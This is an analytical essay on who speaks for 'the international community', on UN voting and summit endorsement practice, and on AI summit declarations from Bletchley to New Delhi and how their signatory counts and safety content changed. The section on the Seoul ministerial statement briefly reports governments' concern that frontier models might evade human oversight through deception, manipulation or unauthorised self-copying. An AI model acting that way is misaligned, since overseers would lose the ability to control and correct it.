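# Who Speaks for the International Community on AI: Declarations, Abstentions and the Legitimacy of Frontier AI Agreements

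## What "the international community" means and how states are counted

Governments, United Nations bodies and journalists use "the international community" to mean all the world's states together, or a view those states supposedly share. Since 2023, governments have produced international texts on artificial intelligence (AI), including summit declarations, UN General Assembly resolutions, pledges about military uses and calls for control of the strongest systems. Officials often present these texts as agreed by the international community. Critics answer that the phrase usually refers to a few powerful states.

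How widely the Bletchley Declaration was supported depends on whether one counts governments or people. The declaration, which came out of a summit in England in November 2023, says that many of the risks from AI are "inherently international in nature", and that companies and governments should develop and use AI safely "for the good of all". Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed it, so about six in seven of the United Nations' 193 member states did not sign in their own name. But the 28 include China, India and the United States, and together they are home to more than half of humanity.

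Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, but the models affect people everywhere. The 2026 calls for control of frontier AI, including the Paris Declaration of November, therefore bear on many countries that have no such company.

### A description, a legal term and a claim

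The plainest use of "the international community" is descriptive. *The 'International Community' as a Legal Notion* (Tams 2018) quotes the Oxford dictionary's definition, the "countries of the world considered collectively". Someone who says that the international community gathers in New York every September means only that delegations meet there, and implies nothing about their views.

The phrase has a more specific meaning in international law. Under Article 53 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets rules for how treaties work, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*. These norms are rules so basic that states may not contract out of them, such as the bans on genocide and slavery. AALCO, a body through which Asian and African governments consult on legal questions, reprints the convention's definition of a peremptory norm as one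 "accepted and recognized by the international community of states as a whole".

The International Law Commission (2022), a panel of jurists whom the General Assembly elects to codify international law, proposed in its draft conclusions on peremptory norms that such a norm must be accepted by "a very large and representative majority" of states. A lone objector therefore cannot stop a norm from becoming peremptory. According to a UN press summary, one delegate in the Assembly's legal committee welcomed the words "and representative" because acceptance should not depend on the size of the majority alone. The Commission was writing about a rare class of rules, and its test need not be applied to a summit communiqué, but it is probably the closest thing in international law to a standard for when most states can count as all of them.

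In *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), the International Court of Justice distinguished the duties one state owes another from a state's obligations "towards the international community as a whole". The case itself concerned duties between states. Belgium had sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a company registered in Canada, and lost because the right to complain belonged to the company's own state. The judges gave the bans on aggression and genocide as examples of obligations to the whole community, and held that every state has a legal interest in seeing such obligations kept. Memeti, who traces the history of the concept, finds in this passage the first appearance of obligations *erga omnes* (owed to all).

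The idea has since gained some legal means of enforcement. Tams describes how the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allowed any state, even one that has suffered no harm itself, to hold another to account for breaching an obligation owed to the international community as a whole. The articles also require all states to refuse to recognise the results of a serious breach of a peremptory norm, and to cooperate by lawful means to end it. The Commission left open whether states may go further, for instance with trade boycotts. Tams's overall judgment is sober. He finds that states still closely guard their control of law-making, and he repeats an old joke that *jus cogens* is a vehicle which "hardly ever leaves the garage", since governments seldom sign treaties that breach peremptory norms.

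Politicians usually mean something stronger than a count of states but much looser than the legal term. When a minister says the international community will not tolerate a missile test, the claim is that states share a view and stand behind it. Most of the dispute is about this rhetorical use. Scholars often explain it by contrasting a society, whose members deal with one another for convenience, with a community, whose members share values and feel bound by them, a distinction borrowed loosely from the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies. Tams thinks the debate would gain from "a little less Tönnies", because relations between states have always mixed both, and the question is how much states share. But nobody has settled how much they must share to count as a community, so speakers can claim one whenever it suits them.

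The phrase became prominent in the UN era, especially in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War raised hopes of an order founded on common values. In April 1999 Tony Blair, then British prime minister, announced a "doctrine of international community" in a speech in Chicago. NATO was then bombing Yugoslavia over Kosovo, and Tams remarks that a few states waged this campaign in the community's name. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, insisted the same year that the community existed and even had "an address". Doubts about whether such a community exists are older. Tams recalls that Georg Schwarzenberger, a mid-century scholar of international law, used to interrupt students who said "international community" when they should have said "international society".

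Newspapers took up the phrase after politicians did. Ibold and Ireri (2012), in *The Chimera of International Community*, counted its uses in major North American news publications at five-year intervals and found none in 1970, 205 in 1980, 1,816 in 1990, 5,511 in 2000 and 9,310 in 2010. These are raw totals, and the growth of the database probably accounts for part of the increase, though it is unlikely to account for all of it. The zero for 1970, the year of the *Barcelona Traction* judgment, suggests that the archive holds little from that year.

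### The charge that the phrase means the West

In *The Clash of Civilizations?*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1993) criticized a related phrase, "the world community", as "the euphemistic collective noun (replacing 'the Free World')" used to give global legitimacy to actions that served the United States and other Western powers. His examples were the UN Security Council's authorization to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and its sanctions on Libya over the Pan Am 103 bombing. Western governments obtained both by dominating the Council, where only an occasional Chinese abstention tempered them. Huntington attributed this view to non-Westerners but added that it held "a significant element of truth".

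In *The Crimes of 'Intcom'*, the linguist and political writer Noam Chomsky (2002) distinguishes two senses of "the international community". In the literal sense, the General Assembly "or a substantial majority of it" will do as a first approximation. In the technical sense, which he calls "Intcom", the term means the United States with some allies and clients. He observes that the United States cannot defy the international community in the technical sense, since it is the main part of it. His examples are occasions when the two groups disagreed. In December 1987 the United States and Israel alone voted against a major General Assembly resolution condemning terrorism, and Honduras alone abstained. In April 2000 the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries with nearly 80 per cent of the world's people, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention" while Western commentators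 were celebrating it as a new international norm.

Chomsky usefully makes the claim checkable, because if the international community means something like the Assembly's majority, one can look up the vote. His second example, a declaration by the Group of 77, is weaker than his first. The Group of 77 is also a bloc, and reporting its declaration as the view of the international community repeats the practice he criticizes, though with a far larger bloc.

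The British journalist Martin Jacques wrote in a *Guardian* column of August 2006 that "the international community" means the West, "nothing more, nothing less", and that the phrase is attractive because it makes the West sound more neutral and respectable. A 2013 volume on Asian approaches to international law, edited by Paik Jin-hyun, Lee Seokwoo and Kevin Tan, contains a similar argument. Media reports may say that the international community opposes a non-aligned country's nuclear programme when most or all of the roughly 122 non-aligned states defend their right to such programmes and the opposition actually comes from a fairly small number of governments. According to the volume, people who use the phrase to imply "all States" often have about 20 affluent ones in mind.

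The 2003 invasion of Iraq openly divided Western governments. In *"International community" after Iraq*, the international relations scholars Buzan and Gonzalez-Pelaez asked what people could mean when they said that the war had damaged the international community. They concluded that in this context the phrase "equates broadly with the West", with an overtone that the West somehow speaks for humankind. They looked for the damage in NATO, the European Union, the UN, the World Trade Organization and public opinion, and judged that the Western community had survived. They also noticed that the phrase gives legitimacy, the right to make rules that others have reason to respect, to whoever acts in its name. That would explain why governments keep using it even after open disagreements like the one over Iraq.

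In *International Law and Hegemony* (2004), the Finnish jurist Martti Koskenniemi describes international law as a field of "hegemonic contestation", in which each party, powerful or weak, tries to have its own preferences accepted as the universal interest. He therefore sees none of this as an abuse of otherwise neutral words. His earlier work, which Tams quotes, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Lawyers can always describe the world either as a community that ought to restrain selfish states or as a set of free states that ought to resist a meddling collective, and the law offers no principle for choosing between the descriptions. If Koskenniemi is right, it is useless to look for the one speaker entitled to the phrase, and better to ask what a given speaker gains by using it and who loses.

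These arguments rely on selected examples, but Ibold and Ireri studied the phrase more systematically. They searched the *New York Times* from 2000 to 2010, where "the international community" appeared in roughly 200 to 350 articles in most years, and read every fifth article, a little over 500 in total. For each, they noted who used the phrase, on what topic and about which region, and whether a reader could tell who belonged to the community. Government officials accounted for 283 of 511 uses (55.3 per cent), reporters writing in their own voice for 33.7 per cent, and people from non-governmental organisations for only 4.3 per cent. The most common topics were civil wars and border disputes (103 stories) and weapons of mass destruction or nuclear programmes (93), compared with five stories about AIDS and four about debt relief. The phrase was used most often about Iraq, Afghanistan and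 Iran.

Ibold and Ireri found it nearly impossible to establish who belongs to the international community in news coverage. Articles made clear that Iran and North Korea were outside it but were vague about who was inside. They conclude that the community in the news consists mostly of "the power holders of Europe and the United States".

That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the figures support. The 55.3 per cent covers officials of every nationality, so it shows that the phrase is mainly used by government officials, but not which governments they represent. An American newspaper will also tend to focus on Washington. And the passages that Ibold and Ireri quote include India's prime minister, Afghanistan's president and a Darfur rebel afraid of losing the international community's sympathy. These people have every reason to know that they do not run the international community, yet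 they still appeal to it, which fits Koskenniemi's account better than Jacques's. The finding that a reader could not tell who the members were is much better supported.

Some writers would drop the phrase. In Project Syndicate's *What International Community?*, Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objects that officials call on the international community whenever something bad happens, and says there is no such thing. In *How the international community faded away*, Debusmann (2019), a former diplomatic correspondent for Reuters, suggests a place for the phrase in the graveyard of clichés, next to "the family of nations". Chomsky, by contrast, thinks the phrase refers to a definite group, but the wrong one.

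Lindberg's *Making Sense of the "International Community"*, a working paper for the same think tank, defends the phrase with conditions. He argues that it names something real, the place where morality and politics meet in liberal ideals. He thinks speakers can and should use it when states clearly agree, but that it "risks becoming a polemical phrase" when they are divided. Patrick's review of the paper, *In Search of "the International Community"*, reports Lindberg's answer to the charge that the idea is Western. Lindberg accepts that the Atlantic countries may have the most highly developed community of values, but notes that other groups, such as the Non-Aligned Movement and the Group of 77, also gather for common ends. In principle, any state can join the wider community if it accepts its fundamental norms and rules.

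Openness of this kind only partly answers the charge. Lindberg's community embodies a classically liberal order, and Huntington argued that ideas such as liberalism and individualism often have "little resonance" outside the West. A state that may join only if it accepts the rules has still had no say in writing them. Part of the trouble is that the two camps mean different things by the term. Tams separates institutionalists, who look for the international community in organisations and above all in the UN, from liberal cosmopolitans, who look for it in shared values and individual rights. Chomsky's literal sense belongs with the institutionalists and Lindberg's with the cosmopolitans, so each can be right about the same vote under his own definition. Lindberg's advice to find out whether states are divided before saying that the international community has agreed is sound on either view.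 Following it requires knowing how states' positions are recorded.

### How a state comes to be in or out of a text

Every member of the General Assembly has one vote, so Nauru's counts as much as India's. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the members "present and voting" for important questions, such as recommendations on peace and security, and a simple majority for the rest. Under the Assembly's rules, only members that vote yes or no count as voting, so abstentions are left out of the count. If 60 states vote yes, 25 vote no and 90 abstain, the resolution passes even under the two-thirds rule, with the support of fewer than a third of all members. An official could truthfully say that the General Assembly had adopted it, but that alone would not show that the international community had agreed to it.

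The table sets out the positions open to a government and what each leaves behind.

| What the government does | What the public record shows | What an observer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Co-sponsors a draft resolution | Its name on the draft or in the record of adoption | Active support |
| Votes yes | A yes beside its name | Support, perhaps with doubts that it voices in a speech |
| Votes no | A no beside its name | Opposition to the whole text, or to one part that matters enough |
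| Abstains | An abstention beside its name | Neither support nor opposition; the reasons are in its speech, if it makes one |
| Casts no vote | A blank | Very little |
| Lets a text pass without a vote | Nothing under its own name | No objection strong enough to force a vote |
| Dissociates itself | A statement in the meeting record | Rejection of all or part of a text that it did not block |
| Endorses a declaration | Its name on the list of endorsers | Political support |
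| Declines to sign a declaration | No name on the list | Refusal, provided that someone asked it |
| Receives no invitation | No name on the list | Nothing about its views |

Co-sponsorship is the most supportive of these positions and the easiest to overrate. A main sponsor or small core group writes the first draft and runs the negotiations. Other governments may add their names at any time up to adoption, some because they shaped the text and others as a courtesy to the sponsor. A list of a hundred co-sponsors is good evidence of broad support but little evidence of who drafted the text.

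An abstention can mean that a government supports a resolution's aim but objects to one paragraph, that it wants to avoid offending either of two partners, or that its capital sent no instructions. Delegations often explain their votes in short speeches, which are the best evidence of motive. In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a substantive resolution by voting no, so when China abstains, as in Huntington's example, it allows the resolution to pass.

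A blank in the voting record is even harder to interpret. A small mission may miss a vote because it has two diplomats and five meetings to cover. Some governments stay away because they prefer not to record a position. Others have lost the right to vote under Article 19 of the Charter, which suspends it for members whose unpaid dues reach the amount owed for the previous two full years. Delegations sometimes tell the Secretariat afterwards how they had meant to vote, and the UN notes this but does not change the tally.

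The Assembly adopts many texts without a vote, when the presiding officer proposes adoption and no one objects. Diplomats call this adoption by consensus, but it requires only that no delegation asks for a vote. A government may keep quiet because it agrees, because it knows it would lose, or because it doesn't want to be seen as one of only a few opponents. It can then make a speech dissociating itself from a paragraph or the whole text, but the resolution stands and press coverage rarely mentions the speech. Sponsors must bargain with every possible objector to avoid a vote, so a text adopted by consensus may contain more concessions to its opponents than one that passes by 150 to 5.

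One resolution can also produce several vote counts. A draft usually goes first to one of the Assembly's six main committees, where every member has a seat, and then some weeks later to the plenary, where the count is often slightly different. Any member may ask for a separate vote on a single paragraph, so a state can vote against a paragraph and for the resolution that contains it, and both votes go on record.

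Summits have no such rules. The host decides whom to invite, usually circulates the draft, and keeps the list of endorsers. Governments may join the list months later. No one can vote against a summit declaration, so a government that dislikes it stays off the list, which doesn't show whether a missing government refused or was never asked. The lists may also mix states with bodies such as the European Union, so two accurate counts of the same declaration's endorsers can differ by one.

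### What the texts can require

The General Assembly can bind its members on internal matters such as the UN budget, but its resolutions on almost anything else are recommendations, which a state can ignore without breaking the law, even if it voted for them. Legal scholars have proposed treating resolutions and summit declarations as sources of law in their own right, but Tams reports that governments and courts have given the idea "short shrift".

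Resolutions still have indirect legal effects through customary law, the unwritten law that grows from the general practice of states when they regard it as obligatory. Judges regularly look to Assembly resolutions for evidence of what states accept as law. The margin of a vote and the speeches around it matter, because a text that a third of the membership refused to support is poor proof of general acceptance. The verb a resolution uses also matters. The International Law Commission asked the Assembly only to "take note" of its conclusions on peremptory norms, and the draft resolution before the UN General Assembly (2023) did so, then took note of governments' comments on them in the next paragraph. In UN usage "takes note" signals neither approval nor disapproval, while a resolution that "endorses" a document commits its supporters to much more.

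Summit declarations create political commitments. A government that breaks one faces embarrassment or loses its partners' trust, but no court can hear a complaint about it. Governments often prefer declarations for that reason, and can agree in a weekend, without parliamentary approval, to wording they would resist for years in a treaty.

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. For most major treaties, a state first signs and then completes its consent by ratifying, usually after domestic approval. Tams cites Article 34 of the Vienna Convention for the rule that a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a third state without its consent. A club agreement among ten governments therefore has no legal effect on the other 183 UN members, though it may affect their economies. By contrast, a new state is bound by all of customary international law from the day it is created, including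 rules it had no chance to influence. Tams considers this perhaps the clearest case of the international community's needs prevailing over individual consent.

States can support a treaty by voting to adopt it, by joining it or by accepting its rules as customary law, and the history of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties involves all three. At the drafting conference in 1969, 79 states voted in favour and 19 abstained. France cast the only vote against, largely because of Article 53, which refers to the international community of states as a whole. The Convention took force only in 1980, once 35 states had joined. France has never signed it. The United States signed in 1970 but has not ratified it, though American officials accept much of its content as customary law.

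## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by South Korea in Seoul in May 2024 with Britain as co-chair, France in Paris in February 2025 with India as co-chair, and India in New Delhi in February 2026. Every summit produced at least one non-binding text. Between the first summit and the fourth, the number of countries endorsing the main text rose from 28 to 89, while the passages about dangerous AI shrank to a couple of sentences. The obvious explanation, that hosts used vaguer wording to win more countries' support, accounts for much of the series but fits the Seoul and Paris texts poorly.

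### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recall in *From Turing to Tomorrow* that a House of Lords committee proposed in 2018 that Britain convene a summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. By the time Rishi Sunak's government held one, ChatGPT had appeared and the subject had narrowed to the safety of frontier AI.

The British government chose which countries to invite to the Bletchley summit. The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries and the European Union under "countries represented". Nine of the 28 are European, three are African (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two are Latin American (Brazil and Chile). Russia is not on the list, and neither is any country from Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands. New Zealand joined in October 2024, bringing the number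 of countries to 29.

China's signature attracted the most attention. Ritchie and colleagues call the text the first major international declaration on AI safety that both China and the United States signed. The signatories singled out frontier AI as a source of particular risk, from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control", and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. They also recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", a stronger warning than most international texts on AI give. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds that such texts, including this one, habitually pair great opportunities with great risks.

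The Bletchley Declaration's commitments are weaker than its description of the risks. Governments resolved to work together on a shared scientific understanding of those risks and on risk-based policies in each country, which might differ "based on national circumstances". They encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" appear five times in total. The only date in the text is in the promise to meet again in 2024.

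The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration did not claim to be the international community. They used "we" for themselves and mentioned "the international community" only once, welcoming its efforts "so far" to cooperate on AI, as though it were a larger body. They did claim to serve everyone's interests, saying that AI should be safe "for the good of all". They also resolved to extend their cooperation to more countries, which acknowledged that the list of signatories was incomplete. The publicity was less careful. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the web page that introduced the text, announced "a new global effort". *Countries agree to safe AI development in Bletchley Declaration*, a notice from the British aerospace and defence trade body ADS, described 28 countries "from across the globe" as acting for "the global community".

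Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, urged him to withdraw China's invitation. A week before the meeting, Sunak defended the invitation, saying that no strategy for AI could be serious without at least an attempt to engage all the leading AI powers. More than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individual experts signed an open letter calling the summit a missed opportunity and a closed event that favoured large technology companies over the workers and communities AI affects most. The organisers' case for a small meeting followed from the same aim as China's invitation, since they had a better chance of getting Washington, Beijing and the heads of the companies that build the models to discuss the models' dangers together if few others were in the room.

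Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, give the fuller version of that case. Their memo drew on a workshop with organisers of the earlier summits, and one of its main contributors, Henry de Zoete, had been Sunak's adviser on AI. They credit the early results to a format that no other body offered: a regular meeting devoted to the most capable systems. A wider agenda, they warn, could move the focus from a core group of advanced developers to a much larger set of companies and entangle the summits in general disputes such as the one over social media. They concede that a narrow agenda may look preoccupied with harm. (Their proposals for redesigning the summits belong with the question of whether a few states may set the rules.)

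The defence is reasonable for a first meeting, and China's signature supports it. But it explains why the list was short, not who was on it. The Americans, the Chinese and the developers could have met without Chile or Rwanda. By adding countries from each region, the hosts were choosing representatives for the rest, and those regions had no part in the choice. Natorski's more general observation, that only a few states take part actively and continuously in the main collaborations on AI governance, applies here too.

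### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later the hosts divided the signatories into two tiers. On 21 May 2024 the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Declaration, with an annex on safety science. The next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three texts.

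The ten are the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Britain and the United States) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. In the annex they traced their cooperation to a leaders' session on safety testing at Bletchley, a smaller meeting within that summit that also did not include China. They backed the creation of government AI safety institutes, which test models and study their risks, and said they aimed to form an international network to advance the science. They listed what they might share, including information about models' capabilities, records of safety incidents, and test data. "Recognizing that all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI", they promised to include a wide range of international stakeholders in "conversations" about governance, but this commitment did not extend to a share in decisions.

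The ministers' list closely resembles the Bletchley one, but without Brazil, China and Ireland and with the addition of Mexico and New Zealand. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the press release that closed the summit, records that Chinese officials, academics and companies came to Seoul and that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety". MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reported the same day that China had attended the ministerial meetings but was not a party to the agreement. Neither account explains why. China's absence from the list is the hardest to interpret, because the state was plainly invited, attended, and left without signing or publicly objecting. At least one Chinese company was among the 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, a separate pledge by developers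 to publish how they would measure and manage the risks of their models.

The ministerial statement covers frontier risk more fully than any other summit text. Ministers described two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. Ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risk would be severe without countermeasures. They wanted proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

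That was a task with a subject and a deadline, which Bletchley had lacked. It was still only a plan, and the ministers worded it cautiously, saying they had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". British officials put it more strongly. Their press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, spoke of a phase in which "the world takes concrete steps". Twenty-seven governments made the plan, one fewer than at Bletchley. China, which had the second-largest AI industry, was not among them.

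### Paris, February 2025

France widened the agenda at its AI Action Summit, which covered jobs, energy, culture and public services as well as safety. The final text is called the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. It is a different document from the Paris Declaration of November 2026, which calls for control of frontier AI. Preparation for the summit was also broader than before. Singh and Verdier, co-chairs of the governance working group, write in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations spent seven months looking for points of consensus.

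The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the statement with an early list of signatories. It opens by mentioning "participants from over 100 countries", including companies, academics and campaigners. A hurried reader could think that 100 countries endorsed it, but just over half that number signed. The priorities are access to AI, openness and trustworthiness, innovation without market concentration, good jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. Signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to start a dialogue on AI governance and a scientific panel at the UN.

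The Paris statement covers safety in one paragraph of three sentences. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "noted" the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on threats to the integrity of information. The statement does not mention frontier models, biological weapons, loss of human control, catastrophe, or the risk thresholds that 27 governments had wanted proposed before the summit.

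Press counts of the signatories run from 57 to 63, and almost all of them are compatible.

- An early copy, in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 numbered entries. They mix states with UN bodies, research institutes and a company, and Estonia appears twice. That leaves 57 states, the figure that Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, also give.
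- The Canadian list omits the companies and institutes and adds Cambodia, which makes 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) used the 58. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60 countries, evidently by counting the two unions as well.
- A later total, in a summit report by Climate Action, is 63 signatories: 61 countries and the two unions. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* has the same 61 countries.

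The best final figure is 61 countries, a little under a third of the world's states. One of the 61, the Vatican, is not a UN member.

The rise from 28 to 61 signatories overstates the growth in support, because much of it comes from the EU. Six member states were on the Bletchley list in their own names, and all 27 were on the Paris list. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that every delegation had voted for EU endorsement by the evening of 6 February, four days before the Paris summit opened. Outside the EU, the number of signatories rose from 22 to 34.

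The two refusals got more coverage than the signatures. The United States did not give a reason. Reuters reported on the day that Washington had not immediately explained its decision, and the Law Gazette reported that it had declined to. Commentators inferred a reason from Vice President JD Vance's speech, in which he told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". A person close to the organisers told PYMNTS that they had expected the American decision. The inference is sensible, but the statement regulates nothing, so Vance's complaint applies better to President Macron, who told the same summit that AI needed rules, than to the statement. If anything in the text itself put the Americans off, it was most likely the support for governance talks at the UN.

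Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson told the BBC that Britain agreed with much of the declaration but felt that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not address harder questions about national security. In July 2025 a minister, Twycross (2025), repeated this in nearly the same words in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, adding that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and on cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following the United States. The two countries' complaints were apparently opposite, and in *France's AI Action Summit* the American think tank CSIS says that they refused "for very different reasons".

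Not everyone believed the British account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. UKAI, a trade association, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners. A British official told PYMNTS that Britain had been unable to amend specific language in the declaration. The three accounts can all be true, but only the first depends on the text being vague, and Britain's conduct a year later makes it hard to accept vagueness as the full explanation.

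Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are also on the Bletchley list but missing from the early Paris list. Three countries joined later, possibly including some of these four. China and India signed. China's vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, told the summit that his country wanted to build a "community with a shared future for mankind", which is Beijing's term for an international community.

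Scholars disagreed about whether the Paris summit was a step back. Tasioulas and colleagues called it a missed opportunity for global governance, but they welcomed the move away from the AI safety agenda of the earlier meetings and did not much miss the passages on catastrophic risk.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first in the series held in a developing country. Its declaration has more signatures than the other summit texts and asks the least of its signatories. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) focuses on access, calling for AI's benefits to reach all of humanity through affordable connectivity, shared tools, training and energy-efficient systems. Each of its seven themes, or "chakras", comes with a product, such as a charter on the spread of AI resources or a playbook for training workers.

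The wording ties governments only loosely to these products. The signatories "take note" of something six times, which is the UN's neutral formula. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, whereas the Bletchley Declaration, which was no more binding, does not contain it. On risk, the signatories observe that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and recognise the value of security, of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of "appropriate policy frameworks". The text does not contain the words "governance" or "human rights", which are in both the Bletchley and the Paris texts.

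That absence largely explains the American signature. On Friday 20 February Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit: "We totally reject global governance of AI." The United States also signed a bilateral statement with India that day, promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". On Saturday its name was on the main declaration. An AFP report carried by Aletihad, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026), pointed out that the text contained no concrete commitments to regulate, so Kratsios had conceded nothing. Britain signed too. It had objected that the Paris declaration offered too little clarity on global governance and too little on national security. That objection applies even more strongly to New Delhi, so either the government had lowered its standard or other considerations had weighed more heavily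 in 2025.

The Indian government delayed the declaration by a day, saying it wanted to maximise the number of signatories. More signatories joined afterwards, so the published totals vary by date.

- On 21 February AFP counted 86 countries. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw, in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), gave 86 countries and two international organisations, hence the widely reported 88.
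- By 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026), Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, which brought the total to 91.
- The embassy's list has 87 countries, the EU and IFAD, a UN agency for rural development. It includes Bangladesh but not the other two, so it dates from somewhere in between.
- Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* has 89 countries and the EU, which is the final total without IFAD.

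The final count of signatories to the New Delhi Declaration is 89 countries and two organisations. A few reports wrongly described all 91 as countries. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026) gives 88 in the article, and no other count matches the 81 in its headline.

The New Delhi declaration drew wider support than its predecessors. The number of endorsing countries outside the EU rose from 34 in Paris to 62, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Myanmar as well as the United States. Twelve African countries endorsed it, compared with three at Bletchley. The total of 91 was still less than half of the UN's membership. About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer, so a fair number attended without endorsing the declaration. Nigeria and Türkiye, both at Bletchley, are not on the embassy's list, and neither are South Africa, Thailand and Uruguay,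 which had signed in Paris. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), an article in the Indian government's magazine New India Samachar, gave the figure of 91 a few lines below its headline. The official statement that The Pioneer quoted made the slightly more modest claim of a "broad-based global consensus".

Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported mixed feelings among those who had hoped middle powers might use the meeting to loosen American and Chinese companies' hold on AI. The summit produced many investment announcements but few binding commitments. The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.

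### Whether breadth cost content

The table shows the size of each group and the firmest commitment its members made on frontier AI. The figures are the latest counts and exclude the EU and other organisations.

| Text | Countries | Outside the EU | Firmest undertaking on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 29 | 23 | Cooperate to identify risks and build national policies on them; no deadline |
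| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 | 7 | Support safety institutes and work towards a network of them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 | 22 | Aim to propose thresholds for severe risk before the Paris summit |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | 61 | 34 | Note the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 89 | 62 | Recognise the importance of security and of voluntary measures by industry |

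The table supports the theory. The three texts with fewer than thirty countries all contain some plan for dealing with frontier risk, and the two with more than sixty contain none. New Delhi is the clearest example. The United States refused a text that supported UN talks on governance, then a year later accepted the New Delhi text, which left governance out, while publicly rejecting the idea. It seems unlikely that a declaration with the Seoul thresholds or Bletchley's references to human rights could have kept all 89.

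The two Seoul texts, issued a day apart under the same hosts, do not fit the theory that more signatories mean weaker content. The 27 ministers agreed tougher language on dangerous capabilities than the ten leaders did. They included ministers from Chile, Kenya, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and other countries with no frontier developer of their own, and they accepted passages on biological weapons and self-replicating models that the leaders' declaration lacks. The leaders were more specific about cooperation between safety institutes, as might be expected, since their countries had such institutes or were building them. A few dozen countries can therefore agree to something fairly definite if the subject is narrow. The Seoul texts do suggest a different trade-off, between exact wording and China's signature, because China signed the looser Bletchley text but not the more exact one in Seoul.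 That may be coincidence, since Beijing's reasons are unknown and Brazil and Ireland also signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul.

The Paris statement poses another problem because it was vague and still lost signatures. Britain gave that vagueness as its reason for not signing. Even a reader who doubts the British account has to explain why Britain and the United States rejected a statement with so little in it after signing much stronger language at Bletchley. The change of administration in Washington three weeks earlier best explains the American refusal, and that change had nothing to do with the number of signatories.

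The main weakness of the theory as a causal explanation is that breadth increased over the same period as other changes that might have thinned the safety passages. France and India wanted summits about access, jobs and growth. Velasco and colleagues, writing before the Paris meeting, treated its many tracks as a deliberate widening of scope by the host. The American government turned against international regulation. With five texts from four meetings, nobody can separate these influences with confidence.

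The drafting of the New Delhi text offers a partial check. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials in Brussels circulated to member states on 10 February, more than a week before the leaders met. It matches the text published on 21 February, apart from small corrections and blanks for the number and names of the countries. Any bargaining had therefore finished by 10 February, and India made no concessions on wording during the extra day it spent collecting names. However, the draft is labelled "revised", so concessions may have come earlier. A host that wants a long list of countries can also write a mild text from the start without anyone demanding it, in which case the aim of breadth would still have shaped the content.

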